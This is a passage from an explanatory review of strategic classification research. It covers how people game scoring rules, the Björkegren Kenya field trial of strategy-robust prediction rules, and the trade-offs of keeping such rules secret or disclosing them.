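Frankel and Kartik note that nonlinear rules can usually do better than linear ones, but that linear rules are simpler and easier to commit to. Björkegren and colleagues have also extended their method to decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions.

Another argument for linear rules applies when the designer doesn't know everything that people can do. Tang, Ho and Liu, in *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*, give the example of a teacher who knows that pupils can study or copy homework, but hasn't thought of private tutors. They judge each rule by its worst result over all the actions pupils might have, and prove that some linear rule does at least as well as any other rule. However, their teacher wants pupils to end up with good features, for instance by studying, and isn't trying to predict anything,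 so the result doesn't show that linear rules are the safest choice for a lender who wants accurate predictions. Finding the best linear rule is also NP-hard in general.

### A simulation with three features

Björkegren and colleagues compare the procedures in a simulation with 10,000 people and three features. The outcome depends almost entirely on the first feature, with a true weight of 3, while the other two have true weights of 0.1. The first feature is also the easiest to game. The second costs twice as much to change and the third four times as much. A random half of the people can game ten times as easily as the rest, and the designer knows this but doesn't know who they are. These are the results in the October 2025 draft of the paper:

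| Rule | Weights on the three features | Loss on the data before the rule is used | Loss once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| First refit | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Second refit | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| 1,000th refit | 3.54, −0.52, 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| 1,001st refit | 0.30, 2.60, −2.16 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

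Under the naive rule, people game the first feature so heavily that it becomes useless. They hardly touch the other two, which are correlated with the first feature's natural level, so the refitted rule uses them to estimate that level. People then game those two features and leave the first one alone. The first feature becomes reliable again, so the next refit nearly restores the naive rule, and retraining never converges. At each refit the designer sees a rule that fits the latest data very well but fails as soon as people respond.

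Björkegren and colleagues chose these parameters to illustrate a case where gaming matters a lot, and the simulated people respond exactly as the estimator assumes. The ratio of 4,198 to 6.86 therefore can't be used to estimate what a real lender would gain. Giving everyone the average outcome, which uses no features, would produce a loss of about 10. The naive rule's loss is about 400 times as large, while the strategy-robust rule's loss is about 30% smaller. Around 60% of the naive rule's loss comes from the average shift in behaviour. The designer could remove that part by changing the constant, but a loss of about 1,700 would remain.

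Retraining also does much better if the designer keeps the old data. In the August 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues repeat the simulation, refitting the rule each time on data from all earlier rounds. The losses in the first four rounds are 4,198, 1,491, 10.1 and 8.6, and they settle at 7.19, only slightly above the strategy-robust rule's 6.86. The pooled data include periods when people were gaming each of the features, so the designer no longer treats a feature as reliable just because nobody gamed it in the last round. A designer who can tolerate two disastrous rounds could get most of the benefit this way without measuring the costs of gaming, though a lender probably couldn't tolerate them.

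They also simulated retraining with cost estimates from their field trial, where gaming was much milder. After about four rounds, the retrained rules for predicting income and intelligence were nearly as good as the strategy-robust ones, but they got worse in later rounds. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence ended up less accurate than if the designer had never retrained it.

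### Dropping features

Designers often use LASSO, a version of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. As the penalty rises, the weights shrink, and features that do little to reduce the error get a weight of zero. This helps when there are many features and few people, because a rule that uses every feature will pick up accidental patterns in the sample.

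LASSO doesn't protect against gaming, since it measures a feature's usefulness on natural behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues show this with a simulation of two features, whose true weights are 1.4 and 1. The stronger feature is eight times easier to game. As they increase the penalty, LASSO drops the weaker feature first, which leaves the designer relying entirely on the one that people can easily change. The strategy-robust rule instead shifts weight towards the weaker feature as gaming gets easier. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, also keeps favouring the stronger feature. It works much like the strategy-robust adjustment only when all the features are equally hard to game.

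A simpler remedy is to remove the features that are easiest to game and run LASSO on the rest. Björkegren and colleagues tested this with data from Kenya, where they predicted people's characteristics from phone use, paid them according to the predictions, and estimated how hard each feature was to game. In their model, when people could see a rule that predicts income, the typical payment error was $3.88 with LASSO on all the features, $3.60 with LASSO on the half that were hardest to game, and $3.59 with the strategy-robust rule. For a rule that predicts intelligence, removing the easier half made the predictions very slightly worse, but the errors of all the methods were within three cents of each other.

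These are a model's predictions, not trial results, but they suggest that leaving out the easily gamed features can be almost as good as using the full method. The designer still has to know which features those are. Leaving them out is likely to do worse when they contain most of the information, because the strategy-robust rule can still use them at a lower weight.

### Randomised rules

A designer can also discourage gaming by leaving part of the decision to chance. In the earlier cutoff example, with a reward worth 100 and gaming costs of 5 or 10 a point, every cutoff from 70 to 80 led to ten mistakes among 200 people, who spent a total of 1,600 on raising their scores.

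Suppose the designer replaces the cutoff with a lottery. The chance of acceptance rises from 0% at a score of about 49.5 to 100% at about 69.5, by slightly less than 5 percentage points per point of score. An extra point is then worth slightly less than 5, so nobody gains by gaming. The designer still makes about ten mistakes on average, but people spend nothing on gaming.

Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg argued for randomised rules in 2020. According to Frankel and Kartik's summary, random decisions can make a rule more accurate and reduce what people spend on manipulation.

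The lottery has disadvantages. A qualified applicant with a score of 60 has only a 52% chance of acceptance, while an unqualified applicant with a score of 59 has a 48% chance. A rejected applicant will find this hard to accept and may well apply again. The designer also has to commit to the lottery. Because nobody games the scores, they show exactly who is qualified, so the designer will be tempted to accept everyone at 60 or above. Once people expect that, they will start gaming again.

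Randomising the weights of a linear reward may not discourage gaming. Björkegren and colleagues point out that people who care only about their average payment behave the same way when the weights are uncertain, so randomising discourages gaming only if people dislike risk.

A designer who makes many decisions in a row can also draw a new rule at random each time, and either tell people which rule was drawn before they respond or keep it hidden. Telling them would defeat the purpose of the lottery above, but it is better in this setting, according to a 2023 result by Ahmadi and colleagues that Hutton and colleagues build on. Each person here can make certain changes without effort or expense, so a lower chance of success doesn't deter anyone, and hiding the draw only makes it harder for the designer to match decisions to people.

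The measure of success is the number of extra mistakes compared with the best single rule in hindsight. If the designer hides the random draw, these mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of decisions. If the designer reveals it, Hutton and colleagues' algorithm limits their growth to the square root of that number, so 100 times as many decisions lead to only about ten times as many extra mistakes. They also prove that when one of the available rules would make no mistakes, randomising can reduce the guaranteed number of mistakes over a short series of decisions but makes little difference over a long one.

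## A field trial in Kenya that paid people by prediction

A designer fitting a strategy-robust rule has to know how hard it is for people to change each feature. Records of past customers don't show this if those customers weren't rewarded for the features. In 2019, Björkegren and colleagues measured this difficulty in Nairobi by paying people to change how they used their phones. They used the measurements to fit rules, paid people according to those rules, and checked how accurate the payments were. They know of no earlier trial that tested a strategy-robust rule on people who stood to gain from gaming it.

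The trial imitated phone-based lending, which was already common in Kenya. CGAP estimated in 2018 that 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave out cash according to a prediction of each person's income or some other characteristic. Like loan applicants, participants could get more money if their phone records resembled those of the kind of person being rewarded.

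### The app and its weekly challenges

The 1,557 participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. There they answered a survey about their income, family and technical skills, and took Raven's matrices, a reasoning test of visual patterns. They also installed an app called Smart Sensing, which ran in the background and recorded when they called and texted, which apps they used, the battery level and the phone's approximate location. The researchers turned these records into more than 1,000 features per week.

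Each Wednesday the app invited everyone to accept a new challenge, and showed them the terms only once they had accepted. This made it harder for people to take part only when the terms suited them. They had until the following Tuesday to complete the challenge, and their money arrived the next day. There were three kinds of challenge:

- In a control week, participants received a small flat payment and didn't have to do anything.
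- A simple challenge put a price on one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers drew the price at random from six amounts. Two of these were negative, and came off a larger base payment.
- A complex challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner.

The researchers used the first 19 weeks for control weeks and simple challenges, which gave them data on natural behaviour and manipulation costs. The complex challenges ran for eight weeks between November 2019 and January 2020, but the researchers discarded one of them after a server failure. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock had registered the trial in September, before the complex challenges began (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2019).

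For each complex challenge, the researchers randomly chose which characteristic to predict, whether to use a naive or a strategy-robust rule, and whether to make the rule opaque or transparent. They fitted the naive rules to natural behaviour using LASSO. With an opaque rule, participants saw only the characteristic being predicted and how much they could earn. With a transparent rule, they also saw the formula in words and could move sliders to see what any number of calls or texts would earn them.

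One of these formulas paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Björkegren and colleagues rounded the weights because people in their focus groups had trouble with decimals. They also limited every rule to three features so that the formula would fit on a small phone screen. After someone saw a transparent rule for a characteristic, they never received an opaque challenge for it.

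### Measuring manipulation costs

The researchers used the linear response from the earlier sections, with one addition. If a person's natural level of some behaviour is x₀ and the challenge pays b cents per unit, the person's behaviour that week is

x = x₀ + γb/c + noise.

Here c is the manipulation cost of the behaviour for a typical person, and γ is the individual's gaming ability. A person with γ = 2 responds twice as much as someone with γ = 1.

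Suppose someone makes 20 calls in a normal week and 24 in a week when each call earns 2 cents. The response of 4 calls equals 2/c, so c is 0.5. One such week is weak evidence, because people's calling varies anyway, but the researchers had records from 7,966 person-weeks. They also set the prices at random. If participants had chosen their own challenges, those who already expected to make a lot of calls would have picked the calling challenge, and calls they would have made anyway would have looked like a response to the money.

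The researchers first estimated each person's natural behaviour from weeks without incentives, allowing for weeks when everyone used their phones more or less than usual. They then estimated how hard each behaviour was to change by finding the values that best explained how people responded to payment. Finally, they estimated how much gaming ability varied by checking who repeatedly responded more or less than these estimates predicted. They scaled these differences down, since some would be due to chance.

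These are some of the estimates, converted into a typical person's response to one cent per unit:

| Behaviour in a week | Estimated cost c | Extra units for each cent paid |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people texted | 5.45 | 0.2 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3,108,632 | almost none |

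A reward of one cent per text produces a response about 14 times as large as the same reward per call. Calls received are more than twice as hard to change as calls made, because they depend on other people. Texts received are almost as easy to change as texts sent, perhaps because people tend to reply to a text. Sending more messages is also much easier than texting more people.

The individual estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. In a simpler analysis that only compares average behaviour, each extra cent per text led to 24.5 more texts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 56. Björkegren and colleagues report such averages for five behaviours, and none of the responses is statistically significant by itself. But the responses across all the behaviours they paid for are jointly significant (p < 0.001).

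The researchers also checked whether paying for one behaviour changed others. When they paid for missed incoming calls, people sent about four more texts for each cent on offer, possibly to ask friends to ring them. But only 5.4% of these side effects were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, so the researchers assumed that paying for one behaviour did not change others.

People differed a lot in how easily they could game the algorithm. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th percentile, so they would send twice as many extra texts for the same money. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so a designer couldn't identify most of the good gamers by asking about skills. The researchers treat the remaining differences as manipulation noise in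 their model.

The data reasonably supported the model's other assumptions. Responses rose roughly in proportion to the price, as quadratic costs imply. People seemed to respond less to deductions than to bonuses, but few faced deductions. People's responses differed most for the behaviours that were easiest to change on average, as expected if a single gaming ability multiplies each person's responses.

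A high estimated cost doesn't always mean that a behaviour is hard to change. The estimate for using an Instagram app on one more day a week implies a cost of over $37,000, but this only means that people didn't use the app measurably more when the researchers paid them to. Someone who already opens Instagram every day can't use it on more days, and others may not have had it installed. The estimation method also raises the estimated cost when there is little evidence of a response. If a lender offered more money for longer, people might find such a feature much easier to game than the trial suggested.

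### Cheaper ways to estimate the costs

Few organisations could run a 19-week experiment before launching a product. Björkegren and colleagues suggest two variations on their method. In one, an organisation that already has a rule makes small random changes to its weights for different customers and observes how their behaviour changes. Because it never sees anyone without an incentive, it has to infer natural behaviour from the model, so the results depend more on the model being right.

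The other variation is for organisations that see each person only once, as a lender might see a loan applicant. To test it, the researchers repeatedly drew one incentivised week per participant from their data and re-estimated the costs. Averaged over many draws, the costs were almost perfectly correlated with the originals, but any single draw could be far off. The estimated effect of technical skills, for example, varied so much between draws that a designer with only one couldn't have trusted even its sign. A lender using this method would therefore need many more applicants than the trial had participants.

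The cheapest method is to ask people what they think would happen. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 13 experts and 158 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For instance, they told respondents that a typical person sent 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if each text earned 2 cents. The workers received a bonus for every answer within 25% of the experimental result, and the best expert won $50.

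The costs implied by respondents' answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents underestimated how much the costs differed between behaviours. Their answers implied that calls were about 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, but the ratio measured in the experiment was about 14. The discrepancy may come partly from the calculation, which gives a lot of weight to people who expected no change at all.

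One worker pointed out that a reward for time spent on calls could easily exceed the price of the calls, and said he or she would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The participants in Nairobi can't have done this on any scale, since the average length of their calls hardly changed. Outsiders may therefore be good at spotting loopholes without knowing which ones people will use.

Rough guesses about costs can still be useful. The researchers fitted new rules with the survey costs and used their experimental model to predict how the rules would perform if people could see them. For income, the typical payment error was $3.88 with the naive rule, $3.64 with the survey-based rule and $3.59 with the rule based on measured costs, so the survey costs gave about four-fifths of the improvement that measured costs did. For intelligence, the choice of rule again made almost no difference.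 These figures come from simulations, as the researchers never paid anyone according to a survey-based rule.

### How the rules performed

The two income rules show what the strategy-robust method changed. In shillings, the naive rule paid

301 + 0.63 × calls made − 0.40 × texts sent + 0.07 × texts received,

and the strategy-robust rule paid

305 + 0.54 × calls made − 0.11 × texts sent − 0.12 × evening texts.

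In the original data, high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters. It replaces texts received with texts sent or received in the evening, which are slightly harder to change.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each payment with the amount the person should have received according to the survey or their earlier phone records. For income, this amount rose in proportion to earnings and reached 1,000 shillings at the 90th percentile. For a yes-or-no characteristic, such as being married, it was either 1,000 shillings or nothing. The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars, averaged over eight characteristics:

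| Situation | Naive rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour, no reward | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| Reward with an opaque rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward with a transparent rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's prediction for a transparent rule | 7.81 | 4.03 |

The naive rules were slightly more accurate on natural behaviour, as expected. When people could see the rules, the strategy-robust ones had an error 51 cents (11%) lower (p = 0.021). Their error was also 7 cents lower when the rules were secret, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089).

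The income challenge was too small to be informative by itself. Under transparency, the strategy-robust rule's error was 19 cents lower, but that difference is based on only 90 person-weeks with one rule and 74 with the other. If the two rules were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

The naive rules also cost more, paying out an average of $3.96 per person per week under transparency, compared with $3.54 for the strategy-robust rules. But overpaying everyone by 42 cents would add only about 2 cents to an error of this size, so most of the naive rules' extra error must have come from paying the wrong people too much, or from overpaying heavily for some characteristics and not others.

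Björkegren and colleagues had expected the naive rules to do far worse than they did. Their model predicted an error of $7.81 under transparency, but the actual error was $4.64. For the strategy-robust rules, it predicted $4.03, close to the actual $4.13. People may have found it harder to act on a formula with three small weights than on a simple challenge that paid for one behaviour. The model also leaves out some limits on behaviour, such as that nobody can send fewer than zero texts.

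The researchers conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that people could easily game, even though it can't predict exactly how much people would game them. If so, a designer may not need very precise estimates of how hard each behaviour is to manipulate. The model was also fairly good at ranking the transparent rules from most to least accurate, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers had used early results from the complex challenges to check how much manipulation noise the model should assume.

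### What people did when they could see the rule

Participants who couldn't see the rule often guessed wrong. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how each rewarded behaviour changed in the complex challenges, and under opaque rules, 61% of the estimated changes were in the direction opposite to the one the rule rewarded. In the income challenge, for example, participants made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than usual, which lowered their pay. They may have thought that high earners text a lot.

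Under transparent rules, about 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. Participants in the income challenge made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of the four changes in the income challenge is statistically significant. Across all the challenges, 21% of the changes under opaque rules were significant and in the wrong direction, compared with 3.5% under transparent rules. Disclosure therefore seems to have helped mainly because people learned in which direction to change their behaviour.

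When the researchers disclosed the naive rules, the error of those rules rose by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Disclosing the strategy-robust rules raised their error by about 11%. The researchers report a smaller increase of 9.3%, because they compare disclosed strategy-robust rules with secret naive ones. That is the right comparison for an organisation that uses a secret naive rule and is considering replacing it with a disclosed strategy-robust one.

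These percentages are uncertain and have changed between drafts of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) put them at 23% for the naive rules and about 8% for the strategy-robust ones, while the 2023 draft by Björkegren and colleagues gave 17% and 6%. In the October 2025 draft, the standard errors are about 6 percentage points for the naive rules and 4 for the strategy-robust ones. In every draft, disclosure harmed the naive rules more.

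A further check by Björkegren and colleagues gives more reason to doubt the 23%. Some participants in the complex challenges had earlier helped determine the cost estimates, which might have given the strategy-robust rules an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without anyone they had previously paid in a simple challenge for a behaviour that appeared in the rule. Under transparency, the results were much the same, with an error of $4.68 for the naive rules and $4.11 for the strategy-robust ones.

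But in this smaller group, the naive rules' error was even higher when they were opaque, at $5.12. That would mean disclosure made them more accurate, which is hard to believe. The opaque figure has a standard error of 45 cents, so the difference is probably noise. Still, the trial provides better evidence that strategy-robust rules beat naive ones under transparency than it does about how much disclosure reduces accuracy.

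### Weak predictions and small stakes

The phone data predicted some characteristics poorly to begin with. The features explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence (R² ≈ 0.03), which Björkegren and colleagues attribute to a fairly uniform group of participants and a short period of observation.

For intelligence, participants who scored above the median on Raven's matrices should have received $10 and everyone else nothing. If the researchers had paid everyone $5, each payment would have been wrong by $5. Even on natural behaviour, the naive rule had a typical error of $4.97. The behaviour contained so little information about intelligence that gaming couldn't destroy much of it, and no way of fitting the rule could have improved it much.

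Weak predictions also lead to weak incentives, because the fitting procedure gives small weights to features that barely predict the outcome. The income challenge advertised a prize of up to 1,000 shillings. But under the formula that started at 200 shillings and added 5 for every 10 calls, someone who sent no texts would have needed 1,600 calls in a week to earn the full amount. According to the trial's cost estimates, a typical person's best response to the naive income rule was to make about one more call and send 11 fewer texts, for about 5 cents more.

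Disclosure raised the error of the naive income rule by only about 4%, so it must have raised the error of the rules for the other characteristics much more on average. Four of the eight characteristics concerned how much people used their phones or how many people they contacted, such as the number of texts they had sent in their first week. A rule that predicts texting probably relies on text counts, which were the easiest feature to change. The pooled result may therefore reflect rules of this kind more than rules that predict income.

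Björkegren and colleagues also chose the characteristics partly because their naive and strategy-robust rules were different enough to compare. This criterion wasn't in the original plan, and they acknowledge that it tends to favour characteristics whose rules are sensitive to gaming. That makes sense for a stress test, but a designer who picked a characteristic at random should expect a smaller benefit from the strategy-robust method.

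The researchers based the trial's strategy-robust rules on preliminary cost estimates because there was no time to pause between the two stages. They later found that their search for the best-fitting costs had stopped too early. Until the last week, a mistake in a formula also slightly distorted the assumed differences in gaming ability. According to the final model, the median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement that a corrected rule would have. These errors are therefore unlikely to have changed the result much, although this calculation relies on the same model that underestimated how well the naive rules would perform.

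It is unclear whether a real lender would see more or less gaming than the trial did. The trial's transparent rules were unusually easy to game, since they had only three features and came with a calculator. A lender's model may use hundreds of features, and few customers could work out how to game it even if they saw all the weights. But the trial's participants had little chance to learn from experience or from each other, because each challenge lasted only a week and participants had different challenges at the same time.

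The average payment was similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80. Participants could keep the money, whereas borrowers have to repay a loan, but borrowers with good scores can also hope for larger loans later. Real lenders also attract professional fraudsters. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about one who spent several months studying a lender's decisions using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a single day.

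## Deciding how much of the rule to reveal

The rules in the Kenya trial, especially the naive ones, made larger errors when people could see them. Secrecy protects a rule because people have to find out what it rewards before they can game it, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed several months to work that out. But people who can't see a rule will struggle to contest a wrong decision, and they can't aim for the behaviour the designer wants.

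A designer can also reveal only part of a rule. A lender might list the features it uses without their weights, name some features it ignores, or tell each rejected applicant what would have changed the decision.

The law may require some disclosure. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision affects them significantly. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but that is also the most useful information for someone who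 wants to game the rule. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the details to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring, although most of the Act's duties for these systems won't apply until December 2027.

### How people read a rule they can see

People can misread even a simple rule. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative applying to college. A bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application, and participants had 10 hours of preparation to divide between the parts. Some participants saw only a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. Each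 of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

With two equally weighted parts, any split that gives each part at least four hours is best. When the résumé mattered much more than the cover letter, the best split was eight hours and two. These are the numbers of participants who gave each kind of answer:

| Parts and weights | Best answer | All ten hours on one part | Other mistakes |
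|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equal | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four, equal | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With unequal weights, most people spread their time too evenly. They gave the most important part about 2.1 hours too few with two parts and 4.1 hours too few with four. In the four-part version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted. With equal weights, everyone who made a mistake spent too long on the résumé, which started with a lower score than the cover letter.

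Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people underrate large weights and overrate small ones. They acknowledge that some participants may have disliked leaving any part untouched, which would produce similar answers. The groups were also small. The researchers mention no bonus for good answers, so people with a real application at stake might take more care.

Someone who works on the wrong features may stop short of the pass mark, believing they have reached it. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that, if the designer keeps the rule fixed, these mistakes help the designer when most of the people who fall short are unqualified and hurt the designer when most are qualified. In the earlier cutoff example, people with a natural score of 60 or more are qualified. With a cutoff of 60, only unqualified people need to raise their scores, so the designer benefits when they stop short. With a cutoff of 80,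 qualified people from 60 to 79 also have to raise their scores to pass, and the designer wrongly rejects those who stop short.

Knowing that people misread the rule doesn't always let a designer make up for it. In one of the paper's simulations, a designer who adjusted the rule to allow for these mistakes still made worse decisions than if people had read the rule correctly.

### How people respond to a rule they can't see

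People who can't see a rule respond to what they imagine it rewards. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with a total of 13,342 participants. In most of them, they told people that either an AI or a human would assess them, without explaining how. People who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical. The table gives the size of this effect in the main comparisons, in standard deviations:

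| Setting | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a job on the website Upwork | 278 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 0.30 |
| Imagined assessment, with a second round days later | 1,138 | 0.26 |
| Real application to join a research pool | 1,789 | about 0.2 |

The research pool provides the best evidence, because Goergen and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to the two kinds of assessor and admission depended on the assessment. Applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm ranked the analytical attributes slightly higher than other applicants did. On Upwork, the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, and most of the other studies rely on what people said they would do.

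In the two-round study, some people first described themselves without being assessed. They rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Hiding the rule therefore doesn't make people behave as they would without an assessment, although these self-descriptions are only a rough guide to what people are really like.

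Goergen and colleagues also calculate that if an employer required a score of 6, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people's answers vary from day to day and some would cross the cutoff even with the same assessor both times. The study didn't measure whether the people selected would have done the job any worse.

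The effect seems to come from a belief that AI gives the most weight to analytical ability. When the researchers asked people to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the effect disappeared. When they told people that an algorithm might well be able to consider emotions and intuition, the effect reversed. When people were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision, the effect was about half as large.

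A designer can correct for a shift that is the same for everyone by changing the constant or the cutoff. But in the representative sample, the effect was stronger among younger adults, so an employer that hides its rule may be comparing people partly by what they believe about AI. Researchers who pay for captions that an AI grader scores highly may have the same problem.

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to predict such responses using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In the paper's model, people weigh losses and effort 2.25 times as heavily as gains. They also overrate small chances and underrate large ones, so a 5% chance of acceptance feels like about 11% and an 80% chance like about 68%. And they know only roughly how close they already are to passing.

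A designer who assumes perfect best responses can make two kinds of mistake. If applicants give up when the designer expects them to game the rule, the designer has raised the threshold unnecessarily and rejects qualified applicants. If applicants game the rule more than expected, the designer accepts unqualified ones.

Lv and colleagues tested the idea with simulated responses on five public datasets, on subjects such as credit and spam, and one artificial dataset. A rule fitted for perfectly rational people lost between 5 and 9 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated people had these biases, and the new method beat it by 9 to 13 points. Because the simulated people had the kinds of bias that the method assumes, the results mainly show how much the biases would matter if real people had them. To use the method, a designer would also have to estimate the biases from people's behaviour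 before and after they respond, which again requires records of natural behaviour.

### How secrecy can make a rule less accurate

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the designer's rule and f̂ is what people believe it to be. The first term is the rule's error when people respond to their belief, and the second is its error when they know the rule. A positive price means that the designer would do better to publish.

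The earlier cutoff example, with one applicant at each score from 1 to 100 and everyone willing to add up to 20 points, shows how this can happen. The table gives the number of wrong decisions if everyone has the same belief about a hidden cutoff:

| What people believe | Mistakes with a cutoff of 80 | Mistakes with a cutoff of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points too low | 20 | 0 |
| 1 point too low | 20 | 0 |
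| Correct | 0 | 20 |
| 1 point too high | 1 | 19 |
| 5 points too high | 5 | 15 |

Suppose the cutoff is 80 and people think it is 79. The true and imagined rules give different results only for a score of 79. But the qualified people from 60 to 78 all raise their scores to 79 and fail, and the one at 79 does nothing and fails too, so a mistake about one score changes the outcome for 20 people. Ghalme and colleagues call these people the enlargement set. It can be large even when people's beliefs are almost right, because everyone who responds ends up close to the cutoff.

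In this model, hiding a rule can only turn acceptances into rejections, because anyone who passes by guessing the rule could also have passed by knowing it. Let E be the share of people in the enlargement set, and let e be the rule's error when people know it. At most e of the E lost acceptances were mistakes, so hiding the rule corrects at most e and adds at least E − e new errors. The price of opacity is therefore at least E − 2e, which is positive when E is more than twice e.

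Ghalme and colleagues measured the price of opacity in a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. The simulated lender used Hardt and colleagues' strategy-robust method. Each applicant inferred the rule from a sample of past applications and the lender's decisions on them. With small samples, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points, and the lender rejected roughly half of the good applicants it would have approved under full disclosure. With 4,096 past decisions, far more than most real applicants could collect, the price of opacity was still about 4 points. Because the researchers used Prosper's own risk scores as the true labels, these figures don't measure how many loans would have defaulted.

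They also used the site's records of who knew whom to simulate applicants who learn only from friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have got a loan if she had left her features unchanged. But nearly all of her contacts had been rejected, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was rejected. Another could have qualified at a reasonable cost, but she had so few contacts that she overestimated what it would take and didn't try.

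### When secrecy is safer

With a cutoff of 60, secrecy helps the designer whatever people believe, because only unqualified people need to game the rule. Ghalme and colleagues also find negative prices of opacity in some of their experiments. Their definition compares hiding a rule with revealing the same rule, but a designer who intends to keep a rule secret would usually choose a different one. If nobody can learn anything about the rule and everyone leaves their scores alone, a cutoff of 60 makes no mistakes. A published cutoff of 80 is just as accurate, but many qualified people have to raise their scores to reach it.

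Secret rules tend to leak, though. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. Suppose that a share s of applicants learn the cutoff while the rest leave their scores alone, and that knowing the cutoff is unrelated to being qualified. A cutoff of 60 then leads to 20s mistakes per 100 people, because informed but unqualified people get through. A cutoff of 80 leads to 20(1 − s) mistakes, because uninformed but qualified people fail. When half the applicants know the cutoff, every cutoff from 60 to 80 leads to 10 mistakes per 100 people, so differences in knowledge do the same damage as differences in manipulation costs.

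Whether the designer should publish the rule depends on how applicants differ in their costs and in whether they learn the rule. If everyone has the same costs, publishing a cutoff of 80 removes all the mistakes, so any leak makes secrecy less accurate than disclosure. If half of the people face a cost of 10 per point instead of 5, the best published cutoff still makes 5 mistakes per 100. A secret cutoff of 60 makes 15 mistakes per 100 if everyone learns it and proportionally fewer if only some do, so it is more accurate than publishing as long as fewer than a third of applicants learn it. This threshold is lower if the people who learn the rule are mostly those who need to cheat. If every unqualified person within reach of the cutoff learns it, hiding it from everyone else achieves nothing.

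The shape of the reward matters too. In Kenya, the strategy-robust rules were more accurate when they were secret, even though the researchers had fitted them on the assumption that people would respond. Payments in that trial rose gradually with each call or text, so a participant who misread the formula slightly would have lost a few cents, whereas an applicant who stops one point short of a cutoff loses the whole reward. Deserving people also didn't need to change their behaviour to be paid correctly under the trial's rules.

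Ghalme and colleagues show that a designer who knows what people believe about the rule can choose one that accounts for how they will respond. The designer could survey applicants about what they think the rule rewards, as Goergen and colleagues did, but would need to repeat the survey as beliefs change. A designer who publishes the rule doesn't have to guess what people believe about it.

### Revealing part of a rule

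*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies designers who reveal true but incomplete information about their rule. For example, a technology company might tell job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, or a lender might announce that it ignores collateral. In the model, people start with a list of rules that the designer might be using and a probability for each. The designer can cross some rules off the list, but never the real one. People then scale up the remaining probabilities and choose the features that maximise their chance of passing minus the cost of changing their features.

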